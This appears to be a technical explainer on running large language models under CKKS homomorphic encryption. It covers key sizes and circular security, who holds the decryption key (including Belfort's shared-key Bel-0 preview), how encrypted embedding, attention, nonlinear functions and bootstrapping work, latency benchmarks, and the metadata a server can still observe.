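| Relinearisation key | $s^2$ | Multiplying two ciphertexts |
| Rotation key | $s(X^k)$, one key for each distance | Rotating a vector |
| Bootstrapping keys | $s^2$, more versions of $s(X^k)$ and, in some designs, a second secret key | Refreshing a ciphertext |

Together these keys can take up tens of gigabytes. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running encrypted models on several graphics processors. Its bootstrapping benchmark uses $N=65{,}536$, a combined modulus $Pq$ of up to 1,747 bits, and keys split into four parts, so one key consists of eight polynomials and takes up about 115 MB. Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot that Belfort released as a preview in November 2026, needs about 45 GB of keys for every secret key, according to the company's *Current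 limitations*. About 390 keys of the size in the *TurboFHE* benchmark would fit in that space.

A user would upload those 45 GB once, which would take an hour at 100 megabits per second. An encrypted prompt for Bel-0 is about 0.5 MB, so the keys use as much traffic as 90,000 prompts. For a million users, the provider would have to store 45 million GB. It would also have to load each user's keys into the graphics processors' memory when that user's request arrives. Even with one user, memory is so tight that TurboFHE's planner chooses which evaluation keys to keep on the processor and which to load when needed.

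### Why the evaluation keys don't decrypt

The server receives 45 GB of material derived from the secret key $s$, but all of it is encrypted under $s$ itself. The most the server can do with an encryption of $s$ is run the decryption formula $b+a\cdot s$ under encryption, as bootstrapping does in an elaborate way, which produces $m$ encrypted again under $s$.

The Ring-LWE argument above does not quite cover these keys. It shows that an attacker can't tell apart encryptions of two messages the attacker has chosen, but an attacker who doesn't know $s$ can't choose $s^2$ as a message. Encrypting a key under itself can break an otherwise secure scheme. For example, any secure scheme could be modified to send the message unencrypted if it is the secret key. The modified scheme would be just as secure for ordinary messages, because an attacker who could trigger the rule would already have the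 key, but it would reveal the key the first time the client encrypted it.

Ring-LWE encryption has no such rule, and part of the worry is unfounded. In the toy example, the pair $a=1$, $b=0$ decrypts to $0+1\cdot 7=7$, which is $s$. Anyone can write down that pair and so produce a ciphertext of $s$ without knowing $s$. An honest encryption of $s$ is this pair plus an encryption of zero, so it gives the server nothing it couldn't have made from the public key. The same construction works for any known multiple of $s$, but not for $s^2$ or $s(X^k)$, whose encryptions the server needs.

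Cryptographers fill the gap by also assuming *circular security*, which means that ciphertexts remain secure even when the attacker has encryptions of these functions of the secret key. No one has proved that this follows from Ring-LWE. A client could avoid the assumption by creating a chain of secret keys and encrypting functions of each one only under the next. But each link would need its own evaluation keys, and the computation would have to stop when the chain ran out, so systems that need to bootstrap repeatedly accept the assumption.

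Kun answers "yes and no" to the broader question of whether FHE's extra structure makes it easier to break. Many cryptosystems have been broken because of their structure, and he suspects that this is why it took from the 1970s until 2009 to find a working FHE scheme. But he sees no evidence that the ability to add and multiply necessarily weakens a scheme. Circular security in particular has weaker support than Ring-LWE. No attacks on it are known, but it has no reduction from lattice problems behind it.

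### IND-CPA and a stolen copy of the server

The guarantee that CKKS offers under these assumptions is called IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers define it as a game. The attacker receives the public key and the evaluation keys and can encrypt as many messages as it likes. It then names two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and hands over the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which it was. The scheme is IND-CPA secure if, for every feasible attacker,

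$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12\right|$$

is negligibly small.

The attacker may choose the two messages, so it knows far more than a real thief usually would. Even if it chose "Can I take ibuprofen with failing kidneys?" and the same question about a failing liver, its guess about which one was encrypted would be no better than a coin toss.

A read-only breach gives a thief no more than the attacker in the security game already has. That attacker holds the evaluation keys, and the encrypted cache and answers reveal nothing beyond what the encrypted prompt does, for the same reason as in Kanpak and Unat's proof. Any program that could extract a fact about the prompt from the stolen files could therefore also win the game.

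The attacker in the IND-CPA game never sees decrypted results. If the client's decrypted values reach the server's logs, or anyone else, the IND-CPA guarantee no longer applies, and with CKKS those values can even reveal the secret key. Zama, a company that develops FHE software, states in its documentation that its default security settings assume the key's owner never shares decrypted results with third parties.

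A thief can also keep the copied files until there is a chance to steal the key. Ordinary web connections use a new key for each session, so a key stolen today can't decrypt last year's traffic. With FHE, each new secret key requires another 45 GB of evaluation keys, which is a strong reason to keep the same one. A thief who copies a year of encrypted conversations from the server and later steals the patient's phone can then decrypt them all. Quantum computers are less of a concern, as far as anyone knows, because FHE relies on assumptions it shares with the NIST post-quantum standards.

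### How large the numbers have to be

Ring-LWE is hard only for suitable values of $N$, $q$ and the error. A larger modulus $q$ allows more multiplications between bootstraps, but it also makes the equations for $s$ easier to solve. This is because the error stays the same size, usually with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and so becomes smaller relative to $q$. Developers compensate by increasing $N$, which makes every operation slower. The relevant modulus for security is the largest one the server receives, which is the $Pq$ of the evaluation keys.

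Developers express the security level as a number of bits, $\lambda$, meaning that every known attack would need roughly $2^\lambda$ operations. Cheon and colleagues ran their first experiments at $\lambda=80$. Developers now usually aim for at least 128, where an attack needs about 280 trillion times as many operations.

Most developers look up parameter values in published tables. Many FHE libraries still build on a set that HomomorphicEncryption.org, a group of researchers and companies, adopted in 2018. Bossuat and colleagues consider those tables somewhat outdated. Attacks have improved, and the 2018 tables relied on an older program to estimate how much computation an attack takes. They also stopped at $N=32{,}768$, half of what You and colleagues use. The tables Bossuat and colleagues published in December 2024 correct these problems, and HomomorphicEncryption.org's *Security Guidelines*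 page still lists them as its more up-to-date set, but they predate any attacks from 2025 or 2026. A developer who wants an estimate based on current knowledge has to run the exact parameters through the Lattice Estimator, the open-source program used for the 2024 tables, which its maintainers still update.

The guidance has a gap on sparse secret keys that is especially relevant to language models. A key is *sparse* if most of its coefficients are zero; Bossuat and colleagues count a key as sparse when fewer than a quarter are nonzero. Bootstrapping takes less computation with a sparse key, because fewer nonzero coefficients in $s$ leave the server fewer extra turns to remove, and it can remove them with a simpler polynomial. Many CKKS implementations therefore use sparse keys, or switch to one for part of the bootstrapping and then switch back.

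Attackers can also exploit the sparsity of a key. Bossuat and colleagues cite eight attacks and analyses that do so, and they left sparse keys out of their tables because the Lattice Estimator could not yet calculate how much computation these attacks need. HomomorphicEncryption.org's security group says it is working on guidelines for sparse keys. Until it finishes them, a client whose system uses sparse keys has to rely on the designers' estimate of its security. Some implementations of CKKS bootstrapping avoid the problem by using ordinary keys, and they are still reasonably efficient.

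Researchers have also trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to recover sparse Ring-LWE secrets. They succeeded in some cases with $N$ up to 1,024 and a fairly large modulus. FHE with such a small $N$ would use a much smaller modulus, and encrypted language models use an $N$ dozens of times as large. Bossuat and colleagues thought it unclear whether the method would work in either case, and set it aside.

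The estimates also don't cover the device that encrypts the prompt. Attackers have extracted secrets from some FHE implementations through side channels such as power consumption. Bossuat and colleagues warn that even a partial leak of this kind can reduce the computation needed for the mathematical attacks.

### Who holds the secret key

The encryption protects prompts from anyone who lacks the secret key, so its protection depends on who holds that key. The simplest arrangement is one key per user, generated on the user's own device. Fan and colleagues assume this for Themis, where the client holds the secret key and sends only ciphertexts and evaluation keys. An attacker who wants to read a user's prompts then has to compromise that user's device or the software on it, which doesn't expose anyone else's prompts.

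An organisation can save storage by using a single key for all its staff. A hospital with 1,000 staff would need 45 GB of evaluation keys instead of 45,000 GB. But if every laptop has a copy of the secret key, a thief who steals one laptop and gets the ciphertexts from the server can decrypt every employee's prompts. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the secret key on a single gateway and giving the laptops only the public key. The laptops can then encrypt questions, but the gateway has to decrypt the answers, and it can decrypt the questions too. Its administrators could therefore read prompts much as the administrators of an ordinary chatbot can, although they would work for the hospital.

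*Threshold decryption* divides the key among several parties so that none of them can decrypt alone. Labourel (2023) describes how Belenios, an electronic voting system, does this: trustees share the election's private key, and no single authority ever has it. Belenios doesn't use FHE, but the idea carries over to CKKS easily because decryption only involves multiplying by $s$ and adding. In the toy, the key 7 can be split into the random-looking shares 60,000 and 40,010, which add up to 100,010 and wrap around to 7. To decrypt the sum from the first table, (66,666, 36,854), each party multiplies 66,666 by its own share:

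$$66{,}666\times 60{,}000\equiv 40{,}006,\qquad 66{,}666\times 40{,}010\equiv 26{,}644.$$

Adding both results to 36,854 gives 103,504, which wraps around to 3,501, the same answer as before.

The toy example omits the fresh random error that each party in a real system adds to its result before sending it. Without that error, anyone who sees 66,666 and 40,006 can divide one by the other and recover the first party's share. In a real system, the parties also have to create the public and evaluation keys jointly, since nobody has the whole of $s$. A dishonest party could change the answer by sending a false result, so Belenios makes its trustees prove that they decrypted correctly.

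If decryption requires all the parties, an attacker has to compromise every one, but losing a single share makes the data permanently unreadable. Other versions of secret sharing let any $t$ of $n$ parties decrypt, so some shares can be lost, but an attacker then needs to compromise only $t$ parties. In either version, privacy now depends on the parties not colluding. Fan and colleagues note the same dependence in systems that split the model's computation among several servers, and one attraction of FHE is that it avoids this dependence.

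Threshold decryption suits data that belongs to several institutions, such as two hospitals that query a model about shared records. It is awkward for a chatbot because, in most current systems, the client decrypts something for every token of the answer, so all the required parties would have to be online and respond each time. A single patient gains little unless the other party is independent of both the patient's device and the provider.

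In the last arrangement, the provider can obtain the secret key. It might generate the keys on its own machines, keep a backup for users who lose their phones, or hold an administrator's copy. The server may still compute only on ciphertexts, but a curious employee with access to the key store can read the prompts, and so can a thief who copies both the ciphertexts and the keys. The protection is close to what AES encryption of stored files already gives, but it takes several thousand times as much computation.

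| Arrangement | Whose compromise exposes prompts | Which prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One key per user | The user's device or client software | That user's |
| One key per organisation | Any machine that holds the organisation's key | Everyone's in the organisation |
| Threshold decryption | Enough key holders to decrypt together | All prompts under the shared key |
| Key the provider can obtain | The provider, or a thief who copies its key store | Those of every user whose key it can obtain |

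In the second and third rows, an outside attacker also needs the ciphertexts, but the server already has them. If a hospital leaks its key to the provider's staff, they can therefore decrypt its prompts.

### Bel-0's shared key

Bel-0's promise of privacy depends on who holds the decryption key. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, Belfort's announcement of 30 November 2026, De Poorter (2026) writes that "only the user holds the key to read the answer", so that neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see the data. Belfort makes the same promise on the preview's web page, where it suggests sensitive topics to try, such as lab results and family medical history.

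In the public preview, however, all users share one secret key, and the white paper's appendix gives the seed that generates it, according to Belfort's page on the limitations. A seed is the starting value for a random-number generator, and anyone who runs the same generator from the same seed gets the same key. Belfort itself says that anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can therefore decrypt it.

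Readers of the toy example are in the same position, since they know that $s=7$ and can decrypt the ciphertexts in the table. If the patient typed the ibuprofen question into the preview, a Belfort employee with access to the server could decrypt it, as could the cloud provider's staff or a thief with a copy of the server's memory. The question would have the same protection as in any other chatbot, from the ordinary web connection and whatever access controls Belfort has on its machines. The preview belongs in the last row of the table of arrangements, and it is an extreme case because the key is available to everyone, not just the provider.

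Belfort is open about the shared key. Its web page tells visitors not to submit real sensitive data, and the announcement also says the preview is for test data only, though it doesn't mention the key. Visitors share a key because the evaluation keys are so large. With one secret key, Belfort only has to store one 45 GB set, and visitors can start typing without uploading anything.

The shared key also limits what an outsider can learn from trying the preview. A server that knows the secret key could decrypt each prompt, run the model on the plaintext and encrypt the answer, and the visitor would see no difference. Nothing suggests that Belfort does this, but a correct answer from the preview doesn't prove that the server worked on ciphertexts. A correct answer would be strong evidence of that if the server had never had the key.

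Belfort reports that testers have already run Bel-0 from start to finish with their own secret and evaluation keys. In future releases, it plans to give each user or organisation a key generated on their own device. De Poorter's sentence can be accurate for those testers. It describes the intended design, but the version the announcement invites everyone to try works differently.

Even if each user had their own key, an intruder could still get the prompt through the client software. Belfort points out that users have to trust this software because it sees the prompt before encryption and holds the key. In the preview, the software is JavaScript that the browser loads from Belfort's website. An intruder who controlled the website could replace the script with a version that sends them the secret key or the typed question.

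## One encrypted request from prompt to answer

The patient's device has made its keys and uploaded the evaluation keys, so it can now send the question about ibuprofen to a server that runs Llama-3-8B. The request goes through these steps:

| Step | Who does it | What is encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Split the question into tokens, look up their embeddings, encrypt them | Client | Nothing until the end of the step |
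| Normalise the vectors and multiply them by weight matrices | Server | The vectors, but not the weights |
| Compute attention | Server | Queries, keys, values and scores |
| Run the feed-forward network | Server | The vectors, but not the weights |
| Refresh ciphertexts that have run out of multiplications | Server | Everything |
| Score every token in the vocabulary | Server | The scores |
| Choose the next token | Client or server | The choice, as far as the server is concerned |

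The server normalises, multiplies, computes attention and refreshes the ciphertexts in each of the 32 layers. It repeats all the layers for every further token of the answer.

### Looking up the embeddings

In Themis, the system that Fan and colleagues built for Llama-3-8B, the client looks up the embeddings itself, so it needs the whole embedding table. At two bytes for each of its 525 million numbers, the table takes up about 1 GB. The upload also grows, because the patient's 42-character question becomes ten embeddings containing 40,960 numbers. With polynomials of 65,536 coefficients, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, so the question needs two ciphertexts. At 60 bits per coefficient, each half of a ciphertext is about 0.5 MB. The client can replace the first half, the random polynomial $a$, with the short seed that generated it. (The seed doesn't have to be secret, since $a$ is part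 of the ciphertext anyway.) That leaves about 1 MB for the whole question.

Cheon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, consider this too much for phones and wearables, and note that a provider may not want to give the table away. In their design, the client encrypts only the token's number and the server looks up the embedding. In an ordinary program, the lookup is a single memory access. A server that can't read the token's number can't use it as an address, so it has to compute with the entire table.

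The small table from the section on unencrypted embeddings shows how this can work. Suppose the client encodes "kidneys" as $x=-1$, "liver" as $x=0$ and "failing" as $x=1$. The first numbers in their rows are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.7, and the polynomial

$$0.3-0.45x-0.55x^2$$

gives exactly those values. The server can evaluate it on an encrypted $x$ and get the first number of the right embedding, without learning which row it came from. It does the same with a different polynomial for each of the other columns. The powers of $x$ are the same for every column, so it computes them only once.

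With a thousand rows instead of three, powers of ordinary numbers would magnify the small errors in CKKS until the result was useless. Cheon and colleagues therefore choose the values of $x$ on the unit circle in the complex plane, where taking powers doesn't change their size. Computing powers takes on the order of $p$ operations for a table of $p$ rows. Earlier work took on the order of $p\log p$ operations to have the server turn the encrypted number into a list of zeros with a single 1 at the right position.

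For GPT-2's table, with 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per token, their method took 24 milliseconds per token, down from 445 with the earlier one. These are averages over 65,536 tokens processed together on a single processor thread, so the whole batch took about 26 minutes. A ten-token question would leave nearly all of that batch empty. The method also needs a compressed table, in which each embedding is the sum of four rows from smaller tables, and compression lowers accuracy. With one set of word embeddings, a film-review classifier's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.7%. They did not test Llama-3-8B's table, which has two and a half times as many tokens as GPT-2's and more than five times as many numbers per token.

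If the client is a laptop with a gigabyte to spare, looking up the embeddings there is simpler and takes less computation. Lookup on the server makes more sense when the provider keeps its embedding table secret, or when the server also has to choose the next token without the client's help.

### Multiplying by the weights

The server has the embeddings as ciphertexts and the weights as ordinary numbers. Multiplying one by the other would be straightforward if CKKS could add up the numbers inside a ciphertext, but it can only add, multiply and rotate whole vectors. Most systems get around this by cutting the weight matrix into diagonals. For a matrix $A$ and a vector $x$,

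$$Ax=\sum_{k} D_k(A)\odot \rho^k(x),$$

where $D_k(A)$ is the $k$th diagonal (wrapping around at the edge), $\rho^k$ rotates the vector by $k$ places, and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=(5,6).$$

The diagonals are (1, 4) and (2, 3). The server multiplies the first by (5, 6) and the second by the rotated vector (6, 5). The products are (5, 24) and (12, 15), which add up to (17, 39), the correct answer.

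*Packing*, the choice of which number goes where in which ciphertext, greatly affects speed but doesn't affect secrecy. Before the server can multiply a ciphertext by a diagonal, it has to encode that diagonal as a polynomial with 65,536 coefficients. Fan and colleagues first adapted THOR, an existing layout designed for a much smaller model, which needed 425,984 encoded pieces per layer. Each piece takes 0.5 MB or more, so storing them would take over 200 GB per layer. The server instead encoded them again during each run, which took about 28 of the 59 seconds per layer. Themis arranges the data so that one encoded diagonal works for several ciphertexts, which cut the time for all the weight multiplications in a layer from 41 seconds to 5.

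Prompt processing fills ciphertexts well because the server handles all the tokens together, but decoding leaves them mostly empty. A single new token has 4,096 numbers, an eighth of what a ciphertext can hold, yet an operation on it takes as long as one on a full ciphertext. One system, MOAI, fills the space with other requests, but a ciphertext has only one secret key, so those requests would have to come from users who share it. Cachemir, which was designed for decoding, instead fills the ciphertext with interleaved copies of the same vector. Each copy is multiplied by a different diagonal, so one multiplication replaces several. This layout needs about a seventh as many rotations as the best earlier layout that Yu and colleagues adapted.

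### Attention and the encrypted cache

In attention, the server multiplies encrypted queries by encrypted keys to get the scores, and later multiplies the encrypted softmax weights by encrypted values. Each of these products needs the relinearisation key, and rearranging the data between them takes many rotations. Themis stores queries and keys so that the scores come out in the order softmax needs, and the softmax weights in the order the next product needs. Together with faster code, this layout cut the time for one layer's query–key products from 9.9 seconds to 0.3.

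During decoding, the server adds the new token's encrypted key and value to the encrypted KV cache. Earlier layouts made this difficult because they assumed a cache of fixed size. Cachemir packs the keys of several tokens into one ciphertext but spreads each value over several ciphertexts, so the attention output is already interleaved for the next weight matrix. Adding a token takes almost no time. Yu and colleagues report that the cache makes inference 11 to 133 times as fast as in THOR, which recomputes everything for each token.

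The encrypted cache takes up far more memory than an ordinary one. In a typical configuration, a full ciphertext with 13 multiplications left is about 9.6 MB, or nearly 300 bytes for each number in it, compared with two bytes per number in an ordinary cache.

### Polynomials instead of softmax, normalisation and SiLU

Three functions in a Llama model involve more than additions and multiplications. Softmax needs exponentials and division. Normalisation divides each vector by its typical size, using $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the average of the squared numbers. The feed-forward network uses SiLU,

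$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

In place of SiLU, the server evaluates a polynomial that stays close to it over a chosen interval. A wider interval or a smaller permitted error requires a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications.

Softmax takes more work because attention scores can vary widely and the exponential grows quickly. The systems use a method by Cho and colleagues that shrinks the scores, takes exponentials over a narrow interval, and then repeatedly squares and rescales the results. Each round of squaring and rescaling undoes one halving of the scores, so scores divided by 4 need two rounds. For example, dividing the scores 4 and 0 by 4 gives 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 2.718 and 1. Squaring these and dividing by their sum gives 0.881 and 0.119. A second round gives 0.982 and 0.018, which is the softmax of the original scores.

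The exponential applies to every score, but each row of scores needs only one divisor, so the exponentials fill many ciphertexts and the divisors only a few. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a polynomial of degree 15 for the exponentials and one of degree 128 for the divisors in its system for Llama-2-7B.

Park and colleagues tested how accurate the polynomials have to be by simulating their errors on unencrypted models and measuring *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With errors of about $2^{-12}$, or 0.00024, Llama-3-8B's perplexity stayed at 6.13. With errors of $2^{-9}$, it rose to 6.33. Fan and colleagues found that some functions tolerate much larger errors than others. Allowing SiLU errors of up to 0.02, about 80 times $2^{-12}$, reduced the average degree of its polynomials from 64 to 23. On a small test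 of eight text samples, replacing all the functions with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79. That test ran on unencrypted numbers, and the paper still has the placeholder "XXX" where it should give the perplexity of the encrypted run.

*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the polynomials by switching between two encryption schemes, CKKS and TFHE. TFHE encrypts one number at a time and can look up an encrypted number in a table of precomputed function values. This suits the single divisor in softmax but not the thousands of exponentials. For a row of 1,024 scores, softmax took 44 seconds with CKKS alone, 58 seconds with TFHE for both the exponentials and the divisor, and 22 seconds with TFHE for the divisor only.

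A single TFHE table has about 2,048 entries, too few for a function as steep as $1/x$ near zero. ROSETTA therefore splits the range into four segments, with narrower ones where the function is steep, and stores short straight lines instead of single values. In a small example by Yu and colleagues, a four-entry table gives $1/0.22$ as 2.963, while two segments of four lines each give 4.571, close to the correct value of 4.545. In simulations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ROSETTA's tables raised perplexity by 1.4% on average, while the single tables of an earlier system, PEGASUS, raised it by 116%.

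### When a number falls outside the range

A polynomial that follows a function closely over one interval can be wildly wrong just outside it. This cubic stays within about 1% of $1/x$ between 1 and 3:

$$p(x)=\frac{224-184x+64x^2-8x^3}{97}.$$

| $x$ | $1/x$ | $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −33.15 |

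If a server used this cubic for the divisor in softmax and the sum came to 5, the attention weights would be negative. The next layer would then receive unusual values, which could push the inputs to its own functions out of range too. A program working on unencrypted numbers could check for this and stop, but the server can't tell a ciphertext of −33 from any other, so it would carry on and return an answer. Even without an attack, the patient might get obvious nonsense, or a fluent sentence that the original model would never have produced.

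Developers choose the intervals by running the unencrypted model on sample texts and recording the most extreme values. Language models make this difficult because a few activations are very large. In Llama-2-7B, the largest input to normalisation was about 2,244. Park and colleagues use two remedies that other researchers devised to speed up ordinary models. Many of the extreme values appear only when the model first processes certain special tokens, so the server puts a few fixed tokens in front of the prompt and computes their keys and values in advance, without encryption. This change alone reduced the largest input to 7.65.

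Other extreme values always appear at the same positions in a vector. The server reduces these by rotating the whole space, as in the secret-rotation scheme described earlier, but this rotation is public and isn't meant to hide anything. A suitable rotation turns (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same length but a maximum half as large. The server can build most of the rotation into the weights beforehand, so that part adds nothing to the encrypted computation.

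The intervals remain estimates. Fan and colleagues widen each one by a factor of 1.2 but say this doesn't guarantee that every input will stay inside. They found that activations were similar overall across two collections of general English text, though they differed at some positions in the model. Source code, another language or a prompt designed to produce extreme values might differ more.

When Yu and colleagues tested the softmax methods of two earlier systems, NEXUS and MOAI, on Llama-3-8B and a DeepSeek model, perplexity diverged on all five sets of text. This happened because both methods subtract a fixed maximum from the scores, and real scores exceeded it. The scores spanned less than 64 in 31 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers but up to 109 in the last, so a developer who calibrated on a typical layer would have got the last one wrong.

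### Refreshing the ciphertexts

Bootstrapping assumes that every number lies between −1 and 1, so the server scales the numbers down beforehand and back up afterwards, using the values recorded in calibration. A number that slightly exceeds its expected maximum loses some precision during bootstrapping but doesn't grow out of control. Park and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to the intervals for the polynomials but not to those for bootstrapping.

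Bootstrapping itself uses up multiplications. In the configuration that ROSETTA shares with Cachemir, a refresh takes 15 successive multiplications and leaves 13 for the model. A single refresh took 19 milliseconds on one H100, a high-end Nvidia graphics processor, in measurements by You and colleagues. Splitting the refresh across eight H100s made it only 1.6 times as fast, because the processors had to keep exchanging data.

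Refreshing a ciphertext before it runs out of multiplications is sometimes faster overall, because operations take longer on a ciphertext with more multiplications left and some stages of the model involve many more ciphertexts than others. Cachemir decides where to refresh by solving a shortest-path problem. Each point on the path is a stage of the model paired with a number of remaining multiplications, and the distance between points is the computation time. Every layer has the same structure, so the planner solves the problem for one layer and reuses the solution. For Llama-3-8B, this planning roughly halved the time spent on refreshing.

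In Themis, one middle layer takes 11.1 seconds for a 128-token prompt:

| Part of the layer | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.49 |
| Weight products for queries, keys and values | 1.09 |
| Attention, including softmax | 1.40 |
| Output weights of attention | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward network, including SiLU | 4.32 |
| Rearranging data | 1.27 |
| Bootstrapping | 2.30 |
| Other | 0.01 |

During decoding, there is only one new token, so the weight products shrink, and the nonlinear functions and the refreshes they require take more than 70% of the time in Cachemir. ROSETTA therefore focuses on those functions.

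### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the server has 128,256 encrypted scores. In most systems, the client decrypts them and chooses the token. Sampling is easy because the decrypted scores are ordinary numbers, so the client can apply any rule to them. The server can't read the token, but it can count the client's requests, which reveals the length of the answer. The client also sees the model's full list of scores, which a provider may not want to share.

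This design also uses a lot of bandwidth. Assuming 60 bits per coefficient, the scores for each token fill four ciphertexts of about 1 MB each, even after the server has reduced them to the smallest modulus. An answer of 400 tokens would require about 1.6 GB of downloads. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, each token's scores take about a third of a second to arrive. This delay is negligible when the server needs half a minute or more per token, but it would be significant if the server needed only half a second.

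Kanpak and Unat's system avoids these downloads by choosing the token under encryption, so the server has to find the largest of 128,256 scores that it can't read. A knockout tournament takes 17 rounds and 128,255 comparisons, although packing lets the server do many of them at once. Each comparison must also be approximated by a polynomial, which is difficult because the result should jump from 0 to 1 the moment one score overtakes the other. If the two best scores are nearly equal, an approximate comparison can give a value such as 0.6. The embedding lookup would then return a blend of two embeddings, which doesn't correspond to any token. To sample instead of always taking the top score, the server could add suitable random noise to the scores before the tournament.

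The server also can't detect when the answer is finished, because the token that marks the end is encrypted like the rest. It can generate a fixed number of tokens every time, which wastes computation on short answers. Alternatively, the client can check the output occasionally and stop the server once the answer is complete, which again reveals roughly how long the answer is.

It is hard to judge from the fastest systems how much time this adds, because Park and colleagues leave token selection out of their implementation and refer to other work on it, and ROSETTA doesn't address it. At present, letting the client choose each token seems the better option for anyone who can stay connected. It avoids the hardest comparison in the computation, and the extra waiting is small next to the time the server takes. It has a disadvantage against a malicious server, because the client decrypts something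 and reacts to it once per token.

### Encrypting only the end of the prompt

Much of a typical prompt, such as the provider's own standing instructions to its model, isn't secret from the provider. Park and colleagues therefore let the client send most of the prompt as plain text. Their system accepts 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted.

The server first processes the public tokens at full speed and stores their keys and values unencrypted. Then it processes the encrypted tokens, which attend to that cache and to each other. The order matters because each position in a Llama model depends on all the earlier ones, so a single encrypted token makes the activations for everything after it encrypted too. A user who wants to hide a name on the first page of a document would have to encrypt nearly the whole document, or rewrite the prompt so that the name comes last. The whole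 answer is encrypted because it comes after the encrypted part of the prompt.

The public tokens still add to the encrypted work. An attention score involves two tokens, and it is encrypted if either of them is. With 128 encrypted tokens and a context of 4,096, each of the 32 attention heads produces about 524,000 encrypted scores per layer, and 97% of them involve a public token. Multiplying an encrypted query by an unencrypted key takes relatively little computation, but refreshing so many ciphertexts would take a lot. The designers therefore designed this part of attention so that the server refreshes only the few ciphertexts that hold the softmax divisors.

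How much privacy remains depends on what the public part reveals. The patient could send the leaflet for ibuprofen as plain text and encrypt only the question. The server's operator would learn that someone is asking about ibuprofen, but not that their kidneys are failing. If the patient attached a guide to dialysis instead, encrypting the question would hide very little. The client has to decide what to encrypt in every prompt, and it can't take back plain text it has already sent.

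### How long a request takes

Processing the prompt and generating the answer are different tasks, and a time for one can't be compared with a time for the other. These are the results for prompt processing:

| System | Model | Hardware | Encrypted tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis (Fan and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 | 366.4 s |
| TurboFHE (You and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128, after 2 public tokens | 94.5 s |
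| TurboFHE (You and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100s | 128, after 2 public tokens | 25.3 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 128, after 3,968 public tokens | 85 s |

The time for Themis covers the 32 layers on the server but not the client's work or the network. Park and colleagues estimated the 85 seconds by timing one layer and multiplying by 32. They used consumer graphics cards, which are much cheaper than H100s, and a far longer prompt than the others, so their result isn't simply worse than TurboFHE's.

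TurboFHE and the system of Park and colleagues are closely related. TurboFHE is a compiler that decides how to divide an encrypted computation among several processors, and for this test You and colleagues gave it their own reconstruction of a newer version of Park and colleagues' method. The closest to a direct comparison in the table is between Themis and TurboFHE on one H100. TurboFHE was almost four times as fast, though the two differ in their polynomials and encryption settings as well as in their code. Eight H100s ran TurboFHE's computation only 3.7 times as fast as one, because parts of each layer have to wait for earlier parts.

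For generating the answer, the results are:

| System | Model | Hardware | Context | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 4,096 tokens, mostly public | 33 s |
| Cachemir, as rerun for ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 512 tokens | 490 s |
| ROSETTA (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 512 tokens | 311 s |
| Bel-0 (Belfort) | Bel-0 | 8 B200s | 128-token prompt, 513 tokens in all | about 0.6 s |

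The 33 seconds are again one layer's time multiplied by 32, and the two A100 results are estimates that ROSETTA's designers calculated from separately timed parts. Cachemir's designers report less than 100 seconds per token on graphics processors, about a fifth of the rerun's time. ROSETTA's designers had rebuilt Cachemir in their own software, with the same encryption settings as ROSETTA, and people rarely tune a rival's system as carefully as their own. The comparison is still informative because the two systems, as tested, differed only in how they computed the nonlinear functions. Without a graphics processor, ROSETTA needed over two hours per token.

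Bel-0 generates 1.7 tokens per second and is the only system in the table that approaches the pace of a conversation. It runs on eight Nvidia B200s, which are one generation newer than the H100, and limits the prompt and answer to a combined 513 tokens. Belfort reported this speed for a preview in which all users share one published key.

At these speeds, generating a 100-token answer for the patient would take about a minute with Bel-0, 55 minutes with the system of Park and colleagues, and more than eight and a half hours with ROSETTA on its single processor. Al Badawi and colleagues found in their survey that encrypted computation is about four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. At that ratio, a token that takes an ordinary server 10 milliseconds would take 100 seconds under encryption.

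## What an honest-but-curious server can still learn

An honest-but-curious server can't read the patient's question, but it can observe the request's time, network address and size, which Belfort lists as things that encryption can't hide. It can also observe which account is paying, how often requests come in and, in most systems, how long the prompt and the answer are. A more serious leak occurs if the server gets values that the client has decrypted. With CKKS, one set of such values can be enough to calculate the secret key.

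### Who asked, and when

If the patient uses a service that specialises in kidney disease, the account alone reveals much of what the encryption was meant to hide. An anonymity network such as Tor can conceal the network address, but FHE users are still unusually easy to track. The server can compute on a ciphertext only with the matching evaluation keys, so it must match each request to its set of keys. This lets it link all requests made under one key, whatever address they come from. To prevent this, a user with Bel-0's key sizes would have to create a new secret key and upload another 45 GB. Employees of a hospital that shares one key are better hidden. If all their requests pass through a single gateway, the server can trace them only to the hospital.

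A client can hide the timing of its questions by sending dummy requests, because the server can't tell encrypted nonsense from an encrypted real prompt. For example, it could send one request every hour and put a real question in the next free slot. But the server would then have to run the full encrypted computation 24 times a day, even if the client had only one real question. Each computation occupies expensive graphics processors for minutes, so few clients would pay for that.

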